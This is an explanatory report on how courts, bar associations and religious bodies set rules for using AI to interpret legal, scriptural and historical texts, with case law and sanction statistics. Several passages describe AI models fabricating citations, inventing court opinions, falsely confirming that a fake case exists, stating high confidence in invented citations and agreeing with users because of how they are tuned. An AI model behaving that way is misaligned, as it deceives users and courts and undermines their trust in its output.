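# How Clergy, Lawyers, Translators and Historians Set Rules for Using AI to Interpret Texts

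## What is interpretive work, and what can go wrong when AI does part of it?

Interpretive work is telling people what a text means or requires when they will rely on the answer. Lawyers, clergy, translators and historians all do it, and many have used AI for parts of it since chatbots came into general use in late 2022. Courts, religious bodies and professional associations have since been writing rules about this use. Some of the rules carry penalties, and others are little more than advice.

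This report is about interpreting authoritative texts, meaning those that a community treats as binding or as evidence. In a brief (a written argument to a court), a lawyer says that a precedent (an earlier decision) obliges the court to side with the client. A pastor preaches on what a congregation should do in light of a parable, or a mufti gives a fatwa (an opinion on Islamic law) on whether a verse of the Qur'an forbids a certain kind of loan. A translator putting a German supply contract into English has to decide whether a verb imposes a duty or only describes what usually happens, and translators of scripture face similar choices. A historian concludes that "the matter we discussed" in an archived letter was a bribe. The letter isn't binding, but other historians will cite the reading as evidence.

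Reliance on AI means acting on its output, or passing it on, without redoing the work. A mufti relies on AI if he asks a chatbot how the classical commentaries interpret a verse and repeats the answer in a fatwa. Verification means checking AI output against the text or source it is supposed to report. The mufti would do this by consulting the commentaries. Disclosure means telling the court, client, congregation or reader that one used AI, and for what.

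### How a language model writes a citation

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, worked out mathematically which mistakes this training tends to leave behind. They proved that a model's rate of erroneous statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling and grammar, but birthdays have no such pattern. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model will at this stage get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The form of a legal citation (two names, a volume, a page,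 a year) recurs in many documents, but the link between one pair of names and one page number is about as arbitrary as a birthday. Later training removes many of these errors. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always answers tends to outscore one that sometimes declines.

Fluency is therefore no sign of accuracy, because a model can write a grammatical sentence that cites the wrong page. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly downloadable models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is some warning of error, but an answer without one is still often wrong. The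 models ran with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and stronger systems may well do better. Asking a model how sure it is does not solve the problem either. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi and European data protection law, models gave an average stated confidence of 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct responses. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people nevertheless use fluency and confidence as everyday cues to credibility.

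Researchers disagree about whether such errors will ever disappear. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when uncertain. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since both can be right if declining does not count as an error. The *Scale* paper also describes a source of error in how developers tune models on human ratings, because human raters prefer answers that agree with them. This should worry advocates in particular, since a lawyer who asks a chatbot for legal authority has usually picked the answer already.

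### Four kinds of error

Suppose a chatbot drafts this claim for a brief about a cargo of spoiled medicine: a carrier that learns of a delay "must warn its customer at once", *Harwick v. Dunmore Shipping* (2011), page 214. The case is imaginary, but the claim illustrates the four ways a real one might fail.

The source may not exist. No court ever decided *Harwick*, so the reference is a fabricated citation, one that points to a case, passage or document that does not exist. The checker has to look up the case in a legal database, which takes a minute or two and requires hardly any legal training.

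Or *Harwick* exists, but the brief misquotes it. The judge wrote on page 214 that a carrier "should ordinarily" warn its customer, and the chatbot turned this usual practice into a strict duty. To catch the error, the checker must get the full text and compare the wording. This is dull but mechanical, and a computer can do much of it when the text is online. It is harder for a historian whose source is in a box in another city, or for anyone quoting in translation, because a translation never matches the original word for word.

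A third possibility is that the source is real and quoted exactly but does not support the claim. The words on page 214 come from the court's summary of what Harwick's lawyers argued, and four pages later the court rejects that argument. Comparing the quotation with the source word for word would not reveal the error. The checker has to read the decision and know enough law to tell a ruling from a summary of one side's argument.

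Finally, the brief may describe *Harwick* accurately but omit that two other appeal courts have refused to follow it, and so present a disputed reading as settled. A checker who reads all of *Harwick* will not discover this, especially if the other decisions came later. The checker has to know the field or research it long enough to find out who disagrees.

Each check takes more work than the one before because the checker has more to examine, from an index entry to a page, then a whole decision, and finally everything else that courts and scholars have written on the point. The later checks also require more skill. A clerk can do the first and perhaps the second, but the last may need a specialist. Passing an easy check is little evidence that a citation will pass the harder ones. In the Saudi data protection test, where a question had a correct answer, 40% of the wrong citations to the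 Saudi law fell within three articles of the right one. A reader who looks them up finds a real article of the right statute on a neighbouring subject, so the error is easy to miss. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) builds its harder test items in much the same way, keeping the case and changing only the page.

Even looking up a citation may not settle whether it is real. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which draws its list of errors from court decisions, includes references that combine the name of one real case with the number of another, so a search by number alone finds a genuine decision. Real references can contain ordinary mistakes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sensibly counts an academic reference with a misspelt author as real if the rest is correct, because it still identifies one work, but counts a reference as fabricated if its identifier leads to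 a different work. The database itself can also contain fabricated cases. *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a post from the University of North Carolina's law library, reports that in 2023 Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, briefly carried the text of one because a judge had attached it to an opinion penalising the lawyers who cited it.

Readers seem most likely to judge by style when the checks take the most work. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. The tasks were interdisciplinary exercises, so the result only suggests how a judge or a bishop might do. It isn't clear that having a second AI do the checking helps. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment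 of Answer Factuality* (2026) inserted unrelated facts into a model's written reasoning to break up its flow, and almost all the AI judges became more likely to reject the answer, apparently because they had been approving the reasoning for its smoothness.

Existing lists of AI errors in law mostly cover the first three kinds. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, sorts the faults into fabricated material, false quotes and misrepresented sources. According to UNC Law Library, Lexis is preparing labels for fictional citations, fictional case names attached to real citations, fictional quotes and fictional holdings. Neither scheme has a label for a disputed reading presented as settled. One likely reason is that a court can establish the other faults by opening the source, whereas advocates have long overstated how settled the law is.

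### Who decides what a text means

In *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976) and the book *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), the American critic Stanley Fish argued that meanings belong to interpretive communities, groups of people who share strategies for reading. On this view, neither the text alone nor the individual reader fixes the meaning. Fish's best-known evidence is a classroom trick from 1971. He told students of seventeenth-century religious verse that a list of linguists' surnames, left on the blackboard from an earlier class, was a poem. Their training led them to interpret it as one at once, reading "Jacobs" as a reference to Jacob's ladder, "Rosenbaum" (rose tree) to the Virgin Mary, and "Thorne" to the crown of thorns.

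The chapter *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?* in the 1980 book applies the idea to disputes between experts. Kathleen Raine argued in 1954 that the tiger in William Blake's poem "The Tyger" is evil, citing the word "forests", which she said always meant the fallen natural world for Blake. Ten years later E. D. Hirsch argued that the poem celebrates the tiger, citing the same word, which suggested tall, straight, orderly forms to him. Both said the matter was beyond doubt. Fish concludes that critics cannot settle the dispute by appealing to the text, because each critic's interpretation has already determined what the word is evidence of.

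The main objection is that texts constrain readings whatever a community agrees. The critic Wayne Booth argued that we are right to rule out at least some readings, noting that no reader of *Pride and Prejudice* he knew had missed the jokes against Mr Collins. Fish agrees that we are right to rule out some readings, but holds that the community rules them out. No student at Fish's university could have passed off a text as a prophecy from the ghost of an aunt, but what counts as absurd changes over time. If a scholar found a letter by Jane Austen that supported reading the novel without irony, that reading might become respectable.

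The Italian novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco (1990) put the objection more forcefully in *Interpretation and Overinterpretation*. He argued that even if readers supply the meaning, they cannot ignore the author's words, which he called "a rather embarrassing bunch of material evidences". If Jack the Ripper claimed to have acted on an interpretation of Saint Luke's Gospel, almost everyone would call it a bad interpretation, and Eco thought a single bad interpretation was enough to show that public standards exist. He located those standards in an "intention of the text", distinct from what the author meant and from what the reader wants.

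The example of the murderer doesn't really challenge Fish's view, since he agrees that some readings are ruled out and disputes only what rules them out. Fish's own examples support the objection better. His students found a place for nearly every name on the blackboard, but Fish admits they had trouble with "Hayes", and it is hard to see why one word should be harder to interpret than another if the community supplies all the meaning. His example of an unironic Austen also starts with the discovery of a letter, which would give critics more words to account for. Fish could reply that a letter counts only among critics who already care what authors intended.

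The easier checks hardly depend on who is right. Fish, Eco and every practising lawyer would agree on whether a database contains *Harwick* and what is printed on page 214. Lawyers also largely share the conventions for telling a ruling from a summary. But when a brief presents a disputed reading as settled, there may be no agreed right answer to check against. The checker can still establish that a dispute exists and who takes each side, which is enough to show that the brief overstates its case, but can't look up which reading is correct. Sometimes an institution eventually decides, as when a supreme court rules on the carrier's duty to warn, but historians have no such institution. Communities can also differ on whether a question is settled at all, since one church may regard as closed a question that another still argues over.

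A chatbot's answer may not show any of this. When Sadi and colleagues removed a detail needed to answer a question, about a third of the models' responses were requests for clarification or refusals. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing. These were quiz-style questions, very different from questions about scripture. But if a model answers a question about a disputed verse the same way, it will give one community's reading without naming the community, and a reader from outside the field will have no way to notice.

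Noticing a problem depends on what the checker has already read, often over many years. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never learning it, because a machine does the work that exercises it. If junior lawyers stop reading whole decisions because a chatbot summarises them, their firms may later have nobody who remembers that *Harwick* is contested. AI researchers have a related worry that their own systems can produce output too plentiful or too difficult for people to check in full. They use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people supervise such work.

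## How did courts and bar associations come to regulate lawyers' use of AI?

American courts began regulating lawyers' use of AI with a rule they already had, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, a lawyer who signs a brief in federal court vouches that its arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. This makes the lawyer a responsible signatory, the named person who answers for a document regardless of who or what drafted it. Since 2023, judges and bar associations have mostly been debating whether the rule is enough and how much checking it requires.

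### *Mata v. Avianca* and the standing orders

In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, a passenger suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart, filed a brief that relied on ChatGPT for its research. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a later appeal court opinion, counts seven non-existent cases in the brief. The citation for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, belonged to a different decision, and the brief named a real judge as part of the panel that had supposedly heard the case. One of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that it was. When the court ordered copies of the cases, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had made up.

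Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and told them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done when the airline first questioned the cases. On Rule 11, he wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeal courts have started quoting that line to other lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

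Other judges were already writing their own rules. On 30 May 2023, three weeks before Castel's ruling, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued what seems to have been the first standing order on generative AI. A standing order applies to every case before the judge who issues it. Starr's required lawyers to certify either that they had drafted nothing with generative AI, or that a human had checked its text against printed law reports or a traditional database. Many judges followed with differently worded orders, so a lawyer with cases before several judges might have to meet different requirements in each. Some judges required lawyers to disclose any use of AI, which on a literal reading could include a grammar checker, while others required only a certificate of accuracy.

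The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for everything filed there. A common objection in the thirteen comments it received was that lawyers already had a duty to be accurate. The judges dropped the proposal. According to Elrod, they had concluded that the existing rules were enough to deter misuse. Canada's Federal Court, by contrast, required a declaration of AI use, and England's Civil Justice Council has since made its own proposals.

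### Opinion 512, duty by duty

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national organisation of American lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI on 29 July 2024. Its ethics committee explained what six existing duties require of lawyers who use the technology, and created no new ones. The ABA cannot discipline anyone, since each state licenses its own lawyers, but most states base their conduct rules on the ABA's model rules, so its opinions are influential. Muchman (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, welcomed the opinion as "thoughtful guidance".

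The first duty is competence. A lawyer need not become an expert in AI but must have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, and must keep that understanding up to date. The lawyer must also check the output to a suitable degree and may not rely on the tool alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim.

Confidentiality is the strictest requirement in practice. Some tools learn from what users type, so one client's secrets might surface in an answer to somebody else, perhaps a colleague in the same firm working for another client. Before entering a client's information into such a tool, the lawyer must explain the risk and get the client's informed consent. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

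The committee required lawyers to tell clients about some uses of AI, but not all. Lawyers must answer if a client asks. Even if the client doesn't ask, they must disclose the use when they put the client's information into the tool in a way that requires consent, when the use affects the fee, or when the output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle.

The duty of candour requires lawyers to be honest with the court. Before filing, they must review AI output, including its citations, and correct any mistakes. They must also disclose decisions that bind the court and go directly against their client. This disclosure rule only partly covers the hardest kind of error, a disputed reading presented as settled. In the imaginary brief about spoiled medicine, the two courts that refused to follow *Harwick* were appeal courts elsewhere. Their decisions would not bind this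 court, so the lawyer could leave them out without breaching the rule.

The duty of supervision requires the people who run a firm to have a clear policy on AI and to train staff to follow it. They must also vet outside vendors, much as they would a contractor who handles client files.

The committee's most concrete guidance is on fees. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends fifteen minutes instructing a tool to draft a document may charge for that time and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. A flat fee that was fair for a week's work may be unreasonable if the work now takes a morning. Lawyers normally may not charge a client for time spent learning to use AI.

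### How much checking is enough?

The committee said the amount of review needed depends on the tool and the task. A tool built for legal practice, or one doing a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where past experience gives the lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on the results. In another of the committee's examples, a lawyer who needs summaries of a large set of contracts tests the tool on a few. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not need to read the remaining contracts.

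National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes both passages. It argues that vendors constantly change their models, settings and safeguards, so a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may not predict how it performs today. The committee had called these tools a rapidly moving target and cited a Stanford study in which specialist legal research products gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. The critic thinks the contract example ignores how much is at stake, whether the few test contracts resemble the rest, and whether the software has changed since the test. Mississippi's bar had adopted the sentence about experience word for word and told lawyers to "trust but verify", which the critic thinks puts the two steps in the wrong order.

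The opinion can be defended against this criticism, at least on court filings. The lighter review appears in its general discussion of competence, where the example is generating ideas. For anything submitted to a court, the section on candour requires lawyers to review the citations and analysis, whatever tool they used. A lawyer who filed unchecked cases because the tool had always been reliable would therefore breach the opinion. Outside court, the amount of checking has to vary to some extent. Summaries of 500 contracts would be pointless if a lawyer had to reread every contract to confirm them, and partners have always checked a trusted colleague's work less closely than a newcomer's. The critic's own proposal, to verify "according to risk", also lets the amount of checking vary.

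Whether experience is good evidence remains in dispute, and the critic is mostly right on this point. A lawyer who has "never seen" a tool invent a case may not have checked. Even careful checking proves less than it seems to. Suppose a lawyer has checked 50 of a tool's citations and found them all correct. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tool's error rate could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations has about a 70% chance of containing at least one bad one, if the errors are independent. The same record might be adequate for deciding which contracts to read first.

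### *Ayinde* and the appeal courts

In June 2025 England's High Court ruled on two cases that it had heard together, under the name *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister challenging a London council's treatment of a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of 45 citations were to non-existent cases, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court listed its powers, which include public rebuke, costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It decided that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was so junior, and referred both lawyers to their regulators. The judges also wrote that guidance on using AI was not enough on its own. They told the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms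 to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases courts would ask whether they had.

The American appeal court opinions of 2026 mostly concern errors that are harder to see. In *Fletcher*, decided on 18 February, the Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misstatements of law or fact in a single reply brief. The brief cited one real decision as reversing a penalty, when the court in that case had upheld it. The lawyer first blamed publicly available versions of the cases and did not mention AI. The judges checked the summaries on the free legal websites she named, could not find the quotations, and ordered her to pay $2,500. Elrod, writing for the court, cited Charlotin's database for 239 cases of hallucination by American lawyers and called the problem one "that is getting worse—not better". The opinion also recounts the court's earlier conclusion that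 existing rules would deter it.

The Sixth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Farris* on 3 April 2026 bears directly on the argument about trusted tools. A court-appointed lawyer was appealing a drug offender's sentence. A member of his staff uploaded the trial documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the company behind Westlaw, and he then spent six hours working on its draft. The judges became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief cited real authorities, but it contained three false quotations and said one decision had reversed a longer sentence when it had upheld it. The lawyer promptly admitted everything and had a clean record over 40 years, but the court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to disciplinary authorities.

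The judges in *Farris* cited Opinion 512 on the risks of AI but required more than its sentence about experience might suggest. They wrote that lawyers must examine "every citation", even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher. They also held that leaving supervision of the AI's work to "staff" fell short of the lawyer's duty. This leaves little room for lighter checking of court filings in that circuit.

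Neither court needed a new rule to punish anyone. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a former federal prosecutor had filed an AI-drafted brief without verifying it. The court stated the principle that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities in a brief "regardless of how they came to appear" in it.

Lawyers whose AI errors are exposed may correct only the most obvious ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted using AI and filed a corrected brief. They removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place.

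### Florida and New York write rules

By 2026, Florida's local courts had issued a variety of orders on disclosing and certifying AI use. The Florida Supreme Court replaced them on 28 May. Under its *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, anyone who signs a court document also vouches that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." The change took effect on 15 June and applies to people representing themselves as well as to lawyers. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

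The rule never mentions AI. A signer need not say which tool wrote the document, and a case invented by a person breaches the rule just as much as one invented by AI. This avoids the need to define AI, which had been a problem with the standing orders. Even an honest mistake breaches the new item, because it lacks the qualification "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", which applies when the signer vouches that there are good grounds for the document. Judges can still be lenient, because the rule says they "may" impose sanctions.

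The rule plainly covers citations to cases that don't exist, and surely misquotations of real ones. It is less clear whether a real case is "accurately cited" when it does not support the claim, and Florida's judges will have to decide that. A brief that cites every case correctly but ignores the other side of a dispute seems to comply.

New York's rule, Part 161, explicitly mentions AI. It requires lawyers and parties who use AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, and to make sure their submissions are accurate and free of fictitious authorities (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). The accuracy requirement is close to Florida's rule. The requirement to understand AI extends the ABA's duty of competence to people who aren't lawyers, and it is hard to see how a court would test whether a tenant fighting an eviction understands a language model.

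### Counting the cases

Judges and journalists cite the size of Charlotin's database more often than any other figure. Willison (2025), Jones (2025, in a mailing-list post), Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) recorded it at different times. Their figures and a copy of the database from early 2026 give the following series.

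| Date | Decisions listed | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | Jones |
| December 2025 | 712 | Ochsner |
| Late January 2026 | 979 | Charlotin |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | TinyApps |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Most of these decisions concern people without a lawyer. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800 in November 2026, roughly a third of the total. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) classed 64 of 100 entries as people representing themselves and 18 as lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. A Canadian count covering January 2024 to March 2026 found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. The 111 is comparable to Charlotin's figure because he also counts decisions.

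All these lists record what a court noticed and wrote about. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions. Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents, and warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. Neither list would include a false quotation that nobody checked, or one that the lawyer quietly withdrew after the other side spotted it. American decisions are also easier to find than most, so a country's total depends partly on how it publishes its judgments.

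The counts are therefore good evidence that the problem exists and of the forms it takes, but not of how common it is. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page by the legal software company Clio, divides about 955 American incidents by some 40 million cases filed since 2023 and gets a rate of one in 41,000. Clio says the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. The rate is also unreliable because many of those 40 million cases will have ended without anyone filing a legal argument. A useful rate would require the number of filings that people drafted with AI, which nobody knows. Without that number for each group, the split of incidents between lawyers and people representing themselves doesn't show who is more careful.

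The trend is a little more informative. By decision date, Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. The daily rate has therefore roughly halved since the summer, though some of that drop will disappear as Charlotin adds late entries. The database grew by 789 cases between 4 June and 23 November, but the quarterly figures suggest that only about 620 of them were decided in that period and some 170 were older. Late entries have less effect on the fall between the first and third quarters.

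Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The Fifth Circuit was more pessimistic in February, before the decline, when it said the problem showed "no sign of abating". The decline may also partly reflect a change in the kind of error. Elrod observed that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. If models stopped inventing cases and started misdescribing real ones, the count would fall because busy judges are less likely to notice the misdescriptions.

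### Have sanctions deterred anyone?

The largest penalties are now far higher than the $5,000 imposed in *Mata*. On 13 March 2026 the Sixth Circuit imposed $30,000 on two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, according to Mealey's' *6th Circuit Sanctions Attorneys $30,000 For AI Errors In COVID-Protest Appeal* (2026). Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the total at over $100,000, presumably because it includes the other side's legal costs. In Ontario a disciplinary tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, the highest such figure in Canada according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a Californian lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance case and ordered him to pay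 up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Courts still impose smaller penalties. The $2,500 penalty in *Fletcher* was half the fine in *Mata*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that nine days before *Fletcher*, the Tenth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $1,000 and referred her for discipline because she cited several non-existent cases in her own lawsuit. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and concluded that courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish a breach.

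Most people who are caught pay nothing. Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions dated 13 to 26 January 2026, and only four include an order to pay money. Of the 18 lawyers in the group, two were ordered to pay. The most common result was a warning. A few judges imposed other requirements, such as a sworn statement with every future filing that the lawyer had personally checked each citation. Some of these cases were unfinished and may have ended in fines later. Still, a lawyer who skips checking citations faces a small chance of being caught and, if caught, a fairly small chance of having to pay. Research on crime has generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity.

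The timing of the cases doesn't show whether publicity and penalties reduced them. Cases multiplied through 2025, two years after *Mata* had made headlines around the world, but far more people were using AI by then, and the total might have been higher without the publicity. The decline in 2026 began around the time of the heaviest American penalties, but the tools were also improving. Comparing lawyers with people representing themselves could separate the two explanations, because better tools should help both groups, while the threat of losing a licence applies only to lawyers. The published quarterly totals don't separate the two groups.

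Sanctions also work only on people who see the risk. The lawyer in *Fletcher* learned of her errors from the court's order, and the one in *Farris* had never used the product for an appeal brief before. But ignorance becomes a weaker explanation each year. In November 2026 the Guardian, as quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in London. The reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared in an internet search. The case came 17 months after the same court decided *Ayinde*.

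## What do religious bodies let clergy use AI for, and what do they reserve to people?

Many religious leaders ask who wrote a sermon, whereas American judges rarely ask who wrote a brief they find accurate. Some of these leaders object to an AI-written sermon even if it quotes every verse correctly and its theology is sound. They treat preaching, or part of the work behind it, as a reserved task, meaning one that a person must do however good the AI's output is. They usually let clergy use AI for research, and much of the difficulty is in defining where research stops.

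### Guidance from four places

In a conversation with the priests of his own diocese on 19 February 2026, Pope Leo XIV invited them in passing to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence" (*Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, English text; Leo XIV, 2026). A homily is the sermon in which a priest explains the day's readings at Mass. This was advice from their bishop, who named no penalty and didn't explain what counts as preparing. The National Catholic Reporter took him to mean writing the homily, which would leave a priest free to ask a chatbot about farming in first-century Galilee.

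The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has nearly 18 million members, according to Deseret News (2026). Its local congregations have no professional clergy, and ordinary members give the Sunday talks, so its rules on preaching apply to any member who gives one. The church added a section on AI to its General Handbook, the manual for local leaders, on 16 December 2025, and summarised it in *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Church employees already had their own rules, the *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the apostle Gerrit Gong introduced in March 2024. These rules require staff to make clear when people are dealing with AI, label AI content if its authorship could mislead, and test outputs regularly. The handbook's four principles don't require members to tell the congregation that AI helped with a talk.

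The church also runs an AI search assistant that answers questions about the handbook. When the assistant launched in March 2025, the church told users to verify its answers through the links it provides, as Deseret News (2025) reported. A local leader may therefore use AI to interpret an authoritative text, the church's own handbook, as long as he checks the answers. Talks are different because the handbook reserves some of the preparation to people, and checking the finished text would not make up for skipping it.

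In Islam, a fatwa usually answers a question about the questioner's own circumstances, and only a qualified scholar, a mufti, may give one. Where the texts do not settle the matter directly, the mufti needs ijtihad, independent legal reasoning from the sources. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (Al-Sharif, 2026) sets out how a mufti may use AI. Jordan's fatwa department published it on its website on 26 April as a researcher's article, not as a ruling, so it carries less authority than the department's own decisions.

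Al-Sharif's guidelines for muftis cite a charter on fatwas and digital transformation from the General Secretariat for Fatwa Authorities Worldwide. The secretariat held a conference on muftis and AI in Cairo on 12 and 13 August 2025, according to Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's fatwa authority. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Ayyad (2025), mentions a "Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence" among the conference's initiatives in *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*. The charters' titles differ, so they may be two documents. Ayyad wants AI to assist scholars, not replace them, which is close to al-Sharif's position.

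Singapore's Islamic Religious Council (MUIS) has gone beyond guidance and developed an AI research tool. Its Fatwa Lab began with 17 researchers studying four subjects, including the use of AI in fatwa research, according to MUIS's *First series of Fatwa Lab*. IftaSG, an initiative under the lab, adapts a large language model to fatwa research for Singapore using selected datasets and carefully written instructions. Singapore's Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth told parliament in *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026) that this makes research faster, deeper and more accurate. The ministry gave no test results, so it is hard to judge how closely scholars need to check the tool.

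| Guidance | Allowed | Reserved to people | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV, to Rome's priests | Not discussed | Preparing homilies | The mind weakens without exercise, and AI cannot share faith |
| The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, handbook | Research, editing, translation and similar tasks | The individual work and spiritual guidance behind talks, lessons, prayers and blessings | AI cannot replace divine inspiration or the work of receiving it |
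| The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, staff principles | Uses that support people's connection with God; a working group reviews anything public | No task by name, but AI may not supplant that connection | God is the source of truth, and AI does not replace the sources he appointed |
| Al-Sharif, for muftis | Collecting scholars' opinions, indexing evidence, helping to define the point in dispute, archiving past fatwas, supporting fatwa institutions | Ijtihad and issuing the fatwa | AI lacks a mufti's qualifications and cannot tell stronger opinions from weaker ones |
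| Singapore's Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth, on IftaSG | Fatwa research | Oversight of final rulings | Complex questions may need context and scholarly interpretation |

All the guidance that mentions research allows AI to help with it. Al-Sharif makes an exception for *nawazil*, major new questions that earlier jurists never faced, and says a mufti should use AI only to understand the facts of such cases. This is sensible, because a tool that finds precedents is least useful for questions that have none.

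Other churches have drawn similar lines. The Southern Baptists' ethics commission accepts AI as an aid to preparation but warns against AI-drafted sermons, according to Christianity Daily's *ERLC Issues Caution Against Reliance on AI in Sermon Preparation*. The Church of God of Prophecy's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers staff, volunteers and ministry partners of the denomination's international offices, accepts AI's help in organising thoughts and suggesting outlines. But an outline settles what a sermon will argue and in what order, so a preacher who takes one from a chatbot may have handed over much of the interpretation before starting to write.

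### Three reasons for reserving a task

Religious leaders give three reasons for reserving a task for people, often in the same document: the AI's output may be wrong, preparing a sermon shapes the preacher, and only a qualified or believing person can perform the task.

Al-Sharif worries that AI does not distinguish the opinion that jurists consider stronger from the one they consider outweighed. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Secretary General Emphasizes Importance of Harnessing AI in Contemporary Fatwa Issuance* reports a similar warning from its head, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, that AI cannot properly weigh conflicting evidence. Both fear, roughly, that AI will present a disputed reading as settled, an error that takes considerable expertise to catch.

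American pastors have the same worry. Barna Group, a firm that surveys Christians, questioned 442 US Protestant pastors online in December 2025, and 94% were wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture. Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* that 60% wanted AI to explain the main interpretations of a disputed passage without choosing one, while only 10% wanted it to pick the best. Al-Sharif divides the work in much the same way, letting AI help define what the scholars disagree about but leaving the mufti to weigh their positions. Practising Christians, whom Barna surveyed separately, were evenly split between the pastors' two options, with 26% for each. They are less likely than pastors to notice if the AI chooses badly.

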